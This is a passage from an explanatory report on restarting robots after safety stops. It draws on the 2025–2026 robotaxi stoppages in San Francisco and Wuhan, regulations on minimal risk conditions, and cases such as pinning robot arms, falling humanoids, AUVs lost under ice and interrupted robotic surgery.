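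If the monitor works, it stops the robot again, and this mistake has no other consequence. But if the fault affects something the monitor relies on, the first stop may have been luck, and the monitor may not stop the robot a second time. Masson's monitor calculates the distance to the zone from the robot's estimated position, so a fault in that estimate could bring the robot to the boundary and also prevent the monitor from detecting that the robot is there.

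An operator can restart a robot without an explanation for the fault if the fault can only be in the main controller, because the monitor still protects people if it happens again. If the fault could be in the monitor's sensors, the brakes or the link, someone has to find it, replace the suspect parts or at least test them before the robot moves. The operator can only tell these cases apart if the robot recorded the monitor's and the controller's readings when it stopped.

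Spacecraft controllers often stop using a suspect part instead of working out why it failed. In June 2012, one of Mars Odyssey's three main reaction wheels, which turn the craft by changing speed, stuck for a few minutes. About eight days later the orbiter was pointing at Mars again, using its spare wheel, according to SciTechDaily. When the Mars orbiter MAVEN had a problem with the unit that measures its rotation, controllers took it out of safe mode the next day by switching it to a mode that relies on the stars. This let them turn the unit off to conserve it, NASA explained. They also cancelled the manoeuvre they had turned it on for. MAVEN could recover this fast only because the star-based mode already existed. In 2022, trouble with the same kind of unit had kept the craft in safe mode for three months, until the team gave it a new program for staying stable, Bartels reported in *Scientific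 American*.

But each time controllers isolate a part, they may use up a spare. In November 2026, another of Odyssey's wheels stopped, and this time there was no replacement. The wheel moved on command in one test, so whatever had stopped it was absent at that moment, but engineers still had to find out whether they could rely on it. Their time was also limited. Jspace News reports that the orbiter needs three wheels, and that without them its remaining fuel would hold its orientation for only one to two months. NASA aimed to resume science and relay work in the last week of November.

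Some faults never recur under test, so a rule that people must explain every fault before restarting a machine would leave some sound machines out of service for good. A more workable rule would let people restart a robot with an unexplained fault if they have isolated the suspect part or checked that the monitor would catch a repeat, and if they limit the robot's speed or area until it has run normally for some time. Whoever approves the checks would then have more responsibility, because the investigator would not have to explain the fault before the restart.

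### Who may authorise a restart

Restarting a robot often requires several permissions. On the runway, the control tower decides who and what may be there, and the operator can move the robot and start it. Somebody also has to decide whether the robot is fit for work because, by Masson's argument, a robot that has come this close to a prohibited zone has probably malfunctioned. The operator is not the ideal person to decide this, since at three in the morning, with the runway due to reopen, an operator has good reasons to restart the robot quickly. Hurried resets commonly undo the benefit of a safety stop.

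An engineer on call could judge the fault from the robot's data, but would not know whether someone was kneeling beside the wheels. The EU machinery regulation requires remote supervisors to see the area before they start a machine. Remote assistants who advise driverless cars have a similar problem, because they can see the surroundings only through the car's cameras.

On spacecraft, by contrast, the fault protection may take steps to preserve the craft, such as switching to a backup radio, but people normally decide when it resumes normal operations. Mars Odyssey entered standby safe mode after a short thruster burn and stayed there until controllers had analysed its data and sent the commands to leave, according to JPL's *Orbiter Enters Then Exits Standby Safe Mode*.

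Distance can make it impractical to wait for permission to restart. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is almost one light-day from Earth, so controllers need nearly two days to send a command and see the result. In October 2026 it fell silent for about 48 hours, then resumed contact before engineers could send a fix. They found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the craft had switched to the backups, as its programming allows. Howell (2026) reports in *NASA's Voyager 1 probe bounces back from communications glitch in interstellar space* that they were still investigating why contact had failed. Nobody had authorised the recovery, but a mistake by the craft could not have injured anyone because there were no people within 25 billion kilometres.

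If the person beside a robot that works among people is not the person with its data, the safest arrangement is to require both of them for a restart. The engineer with the data clears the fault, but the robot stays still until the person beside it has moved away and released a switch or removed a padlock. The drawback is that the robot has to wait for whichever of them is slower, and on a night shift that may well be the engineer.

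## Robotaxi fleets stopped on public roads

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. If one stops in traffic and cannot continue on its own, an employee can usually get it moving again remotely from an operations centre. This works as long as only a few cars need help at a time. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, so many robotaxis stopped within a few hours that their operators could not keep up, and the emergency services had to deal with some of the cars.

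### What a robotaxi does when it cannot continue

An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should bring itself into a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle must enter this state if a failure prevents it from driving or if it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, such as heavy rain or the edge of its service area.

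When coming to a halt, the car should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless the failure is severe, and stop in the safest place that the traffic and road allow. Braking at that rate from 50 kilometres per hour takes about 24 metres, so a car that only brakes will usually stop in its lane. To reach a lay-by or a side street, it has to be able to drive for a while after the fault.

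Remote assistance is advice or permission from a person at a distance. The assistant looks at the car's camera images and answers a question, but the car still drives itself. The EU regulation calls this person a remote intervention operator and forbids them to drive the car. They may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car has proposed. If the car has stopped in a bad place, they may ask it to move to a better one nearby at up to 6 kilometres per hour.

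If that fails, someone has to go to the car and drive or tow it away, which is called manual retrieval. The EU regulation limits manual driving of such a car to 6 kilometres per hour, unless its maker also designed it for a driver. The person may also walk alongside and operate the car by remote control, staying within 10 metres and keeping it in sight.

A robotaxi that cannot move again until an assistant answers needs human help, just as the runway robot does, even if the answer takes only a few seconds.

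### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its part in that day's events in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then goes in turn. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can cross safely, and waits for the answer. The answer usually comes quickly, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion.

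These cars were stopped because their own driving software was waiting for confirmation it had requested, not because a separate safety monitor had halted them. There was no latched stop to reset and no fault to repair, and most of the cars needed only the assistant's answer to restart.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that met the Commission's definition of a stoppage event, which is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest, at most about 64, ended in manual retrieval, and some of the retrieved cars had been parked out of the way of traffic.

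Waymo cautions that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights. Some cars were stuck behind other vehicles or stopped because of erratic drivers, and some stops were routine. It is also uncertain whether a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop.

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it would include a car that waited in a junction for half an hour until an assistant replied, as long as the car then drove itself away. The filing also gives no durations beyond the two-minute minimum.

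In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the following week, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at these lights, the cars would have made at least three-quarters of the crossings without a long wait. The software could evidently handle dark junctions, but the minority of cases in which it sent a confirmation request overwhelmed the assistants.

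### The city's account

The fullest description of the effects on the city is in the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments. It reports 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes.

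The two accounts fit together as follows.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo's cars detect the first dark traffic lights | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation where the power cut began and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own sites are losing power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | Waymo |
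| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is keeping a fire crew from a burning building | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports than at any other time of day | SFMTA |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city had twice messaged the robotaxi companies to avoid the area of the fire, first at 5:32 p.m. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo. At the substation, firefighters had to move the car themselves to make room for the crews behind them. This happened well before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain every blocked street.

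Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the others averaged less than three and a half. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, the large majority of them unrelated to robotaxis. Something similar had happened in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

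The city's figures are a minimum, because its staff do not keep records for evaluating robotaxis and had more urgent work that evening. The figures also combine the effects of the stopped cars with those of the power cut, which would have caused traffic jams anyway. The city did not know where each car had stopped or for how long, because Waymo treats its detailed reports to the Commission as confidential. The SFMTA wants this information to plan for a larger emergency, such as an earthquake, with more robotaxis on the streets.

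### Firefighters moving cars

The San Francisco Fire Department follows a fixed sequence when a robotaxi is in the way. A firefighter walks up to the car and tries to direct it with hand signals. If the car does not respond, the firefighter talks to the company through its external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls, and the firefighter drives the car out of the way.

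Each step takes someone away from the emergency. According to the SFMTA, first responders moved stranded robotaxis in at least four incidents on 20 December. Waymo knows of two cases in which responders switched off the self-driving system and moved the car by hand. The numbers may differ because the company and the city recorded different things.

The problem has also occurred outside San Francisco and without a power cut. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Waymo car blocked ambulances in Austin, Texas, during a response to an active shooter. A single car caused that delay, so answering a large queue of requests faster would not have prevented it.

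### How a queue for remote assistance grows

A fleet can send more requests than its assistants can answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 800 cars on the road and 70 assistants on duty, and that each request takes two minutes. One assistant can answer 30 requests an hour, so all 70 can answer 2,100.

If each car asks for help once an hour, the 800 requests take 1,600 minutes of work, which occupies 27 assistants and leaves 43 in reserve. If each car asks four times an hour, the assistants receive 3,200 requests, 1,100 more than they can answer, and the backlog grows by about 18 requests a minute.

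The queue soon grows more slowly, because stopped cars make no new requests. It levels off when the cars still driving make 2,100 requests an hour. At four requests per hour of driving, that is 2,100 ÷ 4 = 525 cars. The other 275 are stopped, with assistants handling requests from 70 of them and 205 waiting for an assistant.

| Requests per car per hour of driving | Assistants needed to keep every car moving | Cars stationary at any time, with 70 assistants | Length of each stop |
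|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 26 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 54 | 50 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 107 | 275 | 8 minutes |
| 8 | 214 | 538 | 15 minutes |

A passer-by would hardly notice if requests rose from one to two per hour of driving, but a rise from two to four would increase the number of stationary cars more than fivefold. Once all the assistants are busy, doubling the request rate halves the number of cars that can keep driving. Slower answers have a similar effect. If the assistants needed three minutes per request instead of two, perhaps because the streets were dark and crowded, they could answer only 1,400 requests an hour. At four requests per hour of driving, that would keep only 350 cars moving.

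The calculation optimistically assumes that requests are spread evenly and that the cars are independent. Traffic lights in a district go dark together, so the requests come in a burst. The cars can also block one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed this in pictures from San Francisco and wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that assistants may have to free certain cars before others. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may give permission to a car that cannot move because the one in front of it is still waiting. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and suspects that these can cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone.

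In this model, the queue would clear within about ten minutes once requests fell back to one an hour. In San Francisco, most of the reports came after Waymo had suspended its service. One likely reason is that the cars still had to drive through dark junctions to park or return to a depot.

The company in the example could hire 37 more assistants, who would be idle on most days, or reduce how often its cars request confirmation. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It can now mark a region as without power, which gives the cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations at dark traffic lights. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests so that staff can act sooner. In the blog post, Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small and was now adapting them to the fleet's current size.

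Both changes apply only to dark traffic lights. An earthquake could cause a similar surge of questions about rubble or diverted traffic, which a marker for power cuts would do little to reduce. The SFMTA therefore asked the Commission to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the Commission to address in that proceeding.

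### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had its largest driverless operation in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars there stopped in the middle of the road. The police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

In a statement the next day, the police said that numerous cars had stopped and could not move, that the passengers had got out safely and that nobody was injured. They gave a system failure as the preliminary explanation and said they were still investigating. The statement does not include the figure of at least 100 cars, which comes from a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

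Some of the cars stopped on the city's fast ring roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the fast traffic. His trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. Online videos showed that drivers had rear-ended other robotaxis, so the stopped cars were a hazard even though nobody was hurt.

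Some passengers got help much faster than others. One pressed the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds. The system repeatedly disconnected another passenger's calls, and that passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

The most common explanation is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought this more likely than a driving software failure because so many cars had stopped at once. Lu's car had played an automated message about a network issue. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the lost connection had triggered a minimal-risk strategy, which made the cars stop where they were. But neither the authorities nor Baidu had confirmed any of this.

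If the explanation is right, the fault that stopped the cars also cut them off from the people who could have restarted them. This would be worse than in San Francisco, where the assistants could still reach the cars but had too many requests to answer. Without a connection, more assistants would not have helped. The cars would have needed the ability to reach a safer place by themselves. Lu's car may have had this ability, since it left the main carriageway after its emergency system responded.

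Within weeks, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis, told local governments to review their own operations and stopped issuing new licences, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that the nationwide review ended in late June and that some cities then resumed issuing licences. Residents saw Baidu's cars on Wuhan's streets from early July, some with a safety driver.

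By early August, passengers could order rides again in three outer districts, where the roads are simpler and less crowded than in the centre. A city transport official had promised on 2 April that the investigation's findings would be made public. Five months later, Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so passengers and other road users cannot judge whether the same fault could stop the fleet again.

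### Whether a pause in a live lane is a minimal risk condition

Smith thinks that a car that only pauses in traffic to wait for help should not count as having reached a minimal risk condition. The argument concerns J3016, a standard from the engineering organisation SAE International that divides driving automation into levels. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. Companies describe their robotaxis as level 4, which means the car must manage without such a person and reach a minimal risk condition when it cannot continue.

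If any standstill counted as a minimal risk condition, nearly every car could meet the requirement. Smith has therefore pushed for four years to add a "floor" to the concept, a minimum standard that a stop has to meet. A car would be level 4 if it continued safely while waiting for assistance or brought itself to a safe stop. A car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, because it relies on a person to complete the task.

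Under California's regulations, the person who must be ready to take over is by definition in the driver's seat, and a robotaxi has nobody there. If regulators accepted Smith's classification, a company would have to show that its cars can clear the lane by themselves, or put a driver back in them.

Operators argue for caution because a car that misjudges a dark junction can hit someone within seconds, whereas a car that waits delays other people. Waymo gives this reason in its filing, where it explains that the design is meant to keep cars from entering a junction when they should not. A short delay for a second opinion seems worthwhile as long as the answer arrives promptly. Pulling over is not always an alternative. A car in a traffic jam may have no free kerb within reach, and one that moves after a collision can make things much worse, as a car operated by Waymo's former competitor Cruise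 did in 2023.

This is a strong argument for letting a car ask before it crosses, but a weaker one for letting it wait in the lane until the answer comes. The delay is harmless only if it is short and nobody behind the car urgently needs to get past, and the car can't verify either when it sends its request. A time limit would meet part of Smith's objection. For example, after a minute without an answer, the car could look for a place to pull over while its request stayed in the queue. This would not help in complete gridlock, but it would have kept some cars from adding to the gridlock.

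The company's caution also protects it from a crash but delays other people, such as the passengers in the bus behind. When no assistant is available, firefighters do the company's job of retrieving the vehicle, at public expense. Smith writes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles.

### California's rules on stopped robotaxis

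California adopted new regulations for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, and several provisions address what went wrong in San Francisco. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an announcement from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists the main ones:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
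- First responders must have access to a manual override, so that they can move a car themselves.
- Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits. The company must direct its cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised.
- Remote assistants have to meet standards for training and qualifications.
- The department can restrict an individual company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather.

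The company's plan for first responders must also explain how to remove a vehicle from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The department is phasing in some of the rules, but the emergency-response provisions have applied since 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) records.

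A 53-minute call spent mostly on hold would clearly break the 30-second rule. The effect of the two-minute rule is less certain. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the company must issue the direction to its fleet. A car that is waiting for permission to cross a junction, or is stuck behind another robotaxi, may receive the direction in time and still be unable to leave. On Grant Avenue, where the car was in the fire crew's way, the company would have answered the phone faster under the new rules and perhaps decided earlier to let the firefighters move the car.

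The reports on immobilised vehicles could matter more in the long run. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires a company applying for a permit to run a commercial driverless service to include a summary of immobilisations from the previous 12 months. This requirement gives the company a reason to prevent long stops before it asks to expand, but does not by itself give a city the locations and durations that the SFMTA has asked for.

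### The UN draft and the limits on driving off again

The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries in its agreement on vehicle regulations. It will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The regulation would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026).

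The draft leaves open some of the questions that San Francisco and Wuhan raised. Its term "mitigated risk condition" is weaker than "minimal", since it implies only that the risk is lower than it was. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that a vehicle must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. But a separate SAE proposal, *ADS* (2026), noted that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. The regulation also does not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached a mitigated risk condition in such a place. A fleet could therefore stop in live lanes and each car could still count as having behaved correctly.

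The rules on remote assistance are also unfinished. The draft regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The proposal is to define the different kinds of support in the next version.

China may go further. 凤凰网科技 reported in the July article that a draft mandatory national standard, finished in June 2026, requires a car to carry out a reasonable strategy with its own systems, without relying on a remote assistant, if its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would apply to a stop like the one in Wuhan if a lost connection was the cause.

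The EU regulation already limits when a car may drive off again. Under the original 2022 version, which the Commission has since amended, a car may leave the minimal risk condition only after a check that the cause of the stop is gone. The car's self-checks, an on-board or remote operator, or both can confirm this. After a traffic accident, the same checks or operator must confirm that the car is in a safe operating state before it resumes driving.

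A factory robot behind a light curtain often has to wait for someone to press a reset button, but the EU's road rules do not require a person to restart a stopped car. If a car stopped because it had lost its connection, it could test the connection, find that it worked and continue. A hundred cars could do so at the same time without queuing for a person to restart them. Restarting this way is only as safe as the car's self-check, because a car cannot confirm that a cause is gone if its sensors never detected it.

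The limit might not have applied to the cars at San Francisco's dark junctions. The regulation lists confirming a manoeuvre for a stationary car among the operator's ordinary tasks, so a car waiting for confirmation has not necessarily begun a minimal risk manoeuvre. If it has not, the duty to stop in the safest possible place would not apply either. That would leave only a general requirement that the car adapt to the traffic around it, for example by not disrupting the flow.

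The EU regulation requires the car to record every request to a remote operator and every reply, along with the car's position and the time to within a second. If the law gave a city access to these records, the city could work out how long each car had waited and which street it had blocked.

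## When staying stopped is more dangerous than moving

A stationary robot is usually safe because it cannot run anyone over, and most safety rules treat it as safe. But it can still be dangerous, depending on what is around it. For example, drivers ran into robotaxis that had stopped on roads in Wuhan, and a robot arm that stops while pressing against someone's chest can continue to crush it.

A robot that stops when moving would be safer can correct the mistake by moving again, but only if the stop is reversible. Otherwise, the harm builds up until help arrives. A spacecraft in safe mode can usually wait because its designers chose a state in which waiting does little damage, but many robots on Earth have no such state.

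### Weighing the wait against the move

Let *h* be the expected harm per minute while the robot stays where it is, and *W* the expected wait for help in minutes. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt to move causes an accident, and *D* the harm that this accident would do. Staying put is the better choice if

*h* × *W* < *p* × *D*

The two sides are equal when the wait is *pD*/*h* minutes.

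Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless car with a damaged sensor has stopped in a fast lane, 200 metres short of a lay-by. Each minute it stays there, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit hard by another vehicle. If it drives to the lay-by, it has a 1 in 200 chance of an equally serious crash. Counting a serious crash as 1 unit of harm, *h* is 0.001 per minute and *pD* is 0.005, so the break-even wait is five minutes.

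| Expected wait for help | Harm from staying | Harm from moving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.002 | 0.005 | Stay |
| 5 minutes | 0.005 | 0.005 | Either |
| 30 minutes | 0.030 | 0.005 | Move |

The rows differ only in how long the car waits for help, which depends on things like how many remote assistants are on shift. In the earlier example of a robotaxi fleet, a surge in requests for help lengthened each stop from two minutes to eight. That increase alone would reverse the choice here, so a car programmed for the usual wait would make the wrong choice that evening, when hundreds of others were stuck too.

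Relying on the average wait can also miss a safer option. Suppose help comes after two minutes in nine cases out of ten, but takes an hour in the tenth. The average wait is 7.8 minutes, so moving at once does less harm on average (0.005) than staying until help comes (0.0078). But it is safer still for the car to wait two minutes and then move if nobody has come. The wait adds 0.002 in every case, and the move adds an average of 0.0005 because it is needed in only one case in ten. The total is 0.0025, half the harm of moving at once. The car can do this only if the monitor lets it move after the two minutes, so a full stop that blocks all movement rules it out.

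Designers seldom know the harm per minute of staying stopped or the risk of moving. The harm per minute is rarely constant, and the risk of moving changes as soon as someone looks at the scene. A robot that has just stopped because of a fault may also be unable to estimate its own chance of moving safely. That is a reason to compare the harm of staying with the risk of moving at the design stage, separately for each kind of place where the robot might stop, and to give the robot a simple rule.

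### A person caught against a stopped arm

*Safety of interactive robotics*, by Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues, identified 25 severe accidents attributable to robots in Finland, where robots typically work close to people. A robot arm can injure someone by pressing them against a fixed object, and stopping the arm does not release them. Industrial arms usually have brakes that close automatically when the power goes off, so that the arm does not drop. If the monitor cuts the power while the arm is pressing on someone, the brakes lock it there. If the monitor halts the arm but leaves the power on, the motors hold it in position and resist anyone who tries to push it away.

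Stopping an arm that has pinned someone keeps it from pressing harder. But if the person cannot breathe, even a short wait for a technician is too long, and moving the arm is often safer. It can usually back away a few centimetres along the path it came by, since that space was free a moment ago. Backing away would be wrong if a tool had pierced the person or the gripper had closed on their clothing, so the monitor needs at least a reliable reading of where the contact is and which way the arm is pushing.

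Designers can also make it easier for colleagues to free the person. A brake-release control lets people move the arm by hand without power. They have to support a heavy arm before releasing the brakes, because it may fall. A trapped person working alone may not be able to reach the control.

A design-stage model can miss the danger of staying stopped. SMOF assumes that the damage in a catastrophic state is immediate, so it allows no way out of that state. That is reasonable for a blow, but a pinned person's injuries get worse with time. The model does not distinguish between an arm that withdraws after one second and one that stays for ten minutes. Masson's collision rule for the runway robot treats contact with a stationary robot as harmless. This makes sense on an open runway, where anyone who touches the robot can step back, but it would be unsafe beside a wall, where the robot could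 keep a person pinned.

### Robots that need power to stand

A four-wheeled robot stays where it is when it loses power, but a two-legged robot falls over because it can't keep correcting its balance.

If a humanoid robot of height *L* topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at a speed of √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.7 metres, this is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. If its joints go limp, it crumples and lands nearer its feet, but its whole weight still comes down on anyone beneath it.

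Here, the comparison between waiting and moving must also include the harm done by the stop itself. If the robot has landed on someone, even quick help can't undo the impact, and the person may also be pinned.

The ordinary emergency stop suits these machines badly because it always ends with the power off. A category 1 stop would give a humanoid time to kneel or sit down first. But the robot would have to balance accurately for a few seconds, and someone may have pressed the button because it was failing to balance. Kneeling could also make things worse if the robot is holding someone. The designer has to choose between a quick stop that causes a fall and a slower one that relies on a controller that may be faulty. The better choice may depend on whether anyone is close enough for the robot to fall on them.

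ISO, the international standards organisation, is working on a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing machines. According to the original proposal to ISO, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, and the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of a robot that travels.

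Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on a safety standard covering humanoids began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean a finished standard around the middle of 2028. The text is now a committee draft, on which national bodies comment, and in March 2026 DIN, the German standards institute, opened a project to adopt the finished standard. But the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover humanoids that help in homes or shops.

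### An emergency ascent under ice

An underwater vehicle in trouble normally drops a weight and floats to the surface, where it can send its position by satellite and a ship can pick it up. This works so well that Griffiths and Trembanis, in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, describe open water as a relatively benign place for such vehicles. Under an Antarctic ice shelf, a vehicle that drops its weight rises against the underside of ice that is often hundreds of metres thick, where its satellite link is useless and almost nobody can reach it.

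On 16 February 2005, Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost the research vehicle Autosub2 under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the seaward edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concluded that a technical failure had caused the loss. The inquiry judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely, but could not determine which had occurred because nobody could recover the vehicle and examine it.

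Press accounts are more definite than the inquiry. *The ice pack may shut the door in our face* (Fazackerley, 2005) says the robot had tried to float to the surface, and Marine Technology News' *AUVs Under Ice* reports that its emergency beacon was heard, which indicated an abort. The inquiry's even odds are the safer reading. If the robot did abort, it was trapped under the ice by a function meant to save it.

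The cause of an abort can be minor. During open-water trials and surveys in 2005 and 2006, network failures made the successor vehicle, Autosub3, abort three missions. Later tests traced a general problem to badly crimped joints in the wiring. Faults like these waste a few hours at sea if the vehicle can surface, but the vehicle is lost if it cannot.

Griffiths and Trembanis use a fault from 1999 to show how much the risk of losing a vehicle depends on its surroundings. A software bug left an earlier vehicle, Autosub1, circling at its correct depth in the North Sea. Its support ship easily found it by listening for its acoustic signal. One expert then estimated how likely the same bug would be to cause the loss of the vehicle in each of four environments.

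| Environment | Estimated chance of loss | The expert's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.001 | A beacon, the emergency release or the satellite transmitter would have to fail as well |
| Coast | 0.003 | Extra time on the surface exposes the vehicle to more hazards |
| Sea ice | 0.1 | A rescue is very possible but not certain |
| Shelf ice | 0.7 | The loss is certain if the bug appears, but the mission may end first |

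These figures come from one expert and served as a sample answer for a questionnaire. Even so, the 700-fold difference between open water and shelf ice is too large to attribute to one person's judgement.

A robot that stops under an ice shelf can expect to wait practically forever for help, so any attempt to leave that has some chance of success is better than stopping. *Enabling Under Ice Glider Operations* (Wang, Allsup and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the Slocum glider, an underwater vehicle that travels by repeatedly sinking and rising. The standard glider aborts if a leak sensor's voltage, normally 2.5 volts, drops below 2. Wang and colleagues write that this abort "should be prohibited" under ice.

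Their additional controller instead responds to a leak by sending the glider to a shallower depth, where the water pressure on the hull is lower, and turning it towards open water. Every few dives the glider rises gently to check for a GPS signal. If it receives one, it surfaces; otherwise, it dives again.

Low battery power also makes the glider turn round at once. The controller then has to recalculate when it should surface. If *T*_e is the planned surfacing time, *T*_p the planned time for turning back and *T*_l the time at which the power runs low, the new surfacing time is

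*T*_e − 2(*T*_p − *T*_l)

The formula has a factor of 2 because the glider skips the rest of the way in and the same distance on the way out. If a glider is due to turn back after 10 hours and surface after 22, but runs low after 4, it turns back early and surfaces after 10. The formula assumes that the glider covers the ground at the same speed in both directions, so a strong current could bring it up too early, which is one reason to check for ice before it surfaces.

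Wang and colleagues tested the system in the laboratory and at sea, then used it on short missions under ice in Antarctica's Weddell Sea. The glider still needs working steering and enough power to get out from under the ice, so it is best to find faults in either before it goes in.

According to *Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Exploration of the Ocean Cavity*, each of Autosub3's runs beneath the Pine Island Glacier's ice shelf began, as a precaution, with five hours in open water, where its operators could monitor it and still order an abort. The vehicle went on to cover 510 kilometres under the ice. Five hours would catch many faults, but not the bug of 1999, which took at least seven hours to appear. In 2024 another vehicle, Ran, disappeared without trace under an ice shelf in West Antarctica, two years after it had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres beneath the same shelf, Marine Technology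 News reports.

### A halt in the middle of an operation

A surgical robot holds instruments inside a patient while a surgeon controls them from a console. If the system detects an error, it can halt the instruments to prevent uncontrolled movement. But the patient is still under anaesthetic with the operation unfinished, and any bleeding continues.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. In 1,104 of them (10.4%), the problem interrupted the procedure. Surgical teams restarted the system in 334 cases, changed to a technique without the robot in 780 and postponed the operation in 270. These figures overlap because a team might restart the system and then give up on it.

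The closest match to a safety stop is Alemzadeh and colleagues' category of "system errors", in which the robot displayed an error code or went into a fault state. Only some of these states were recoverable.

| | All reports | System errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 10,624 | 536 |
| Restarted the system | 334 (3.1%) | 231 (43.1%) |
| Changed to a technique without the robot | 780 (7.3%) | 330 (61.6%) |
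| Postponed the operation | 270 (2.5%) | 133 (24.8%) |

After a system error, the team more often finished the operation without the robot than restarted it. Few of the machines described so far allow this. The surgeon is a few steps away and can complete the operation by other means, so the patient does not have to wait for a repair. The staff first have to remove the instruments, opening by hand any that are gripping tissue.

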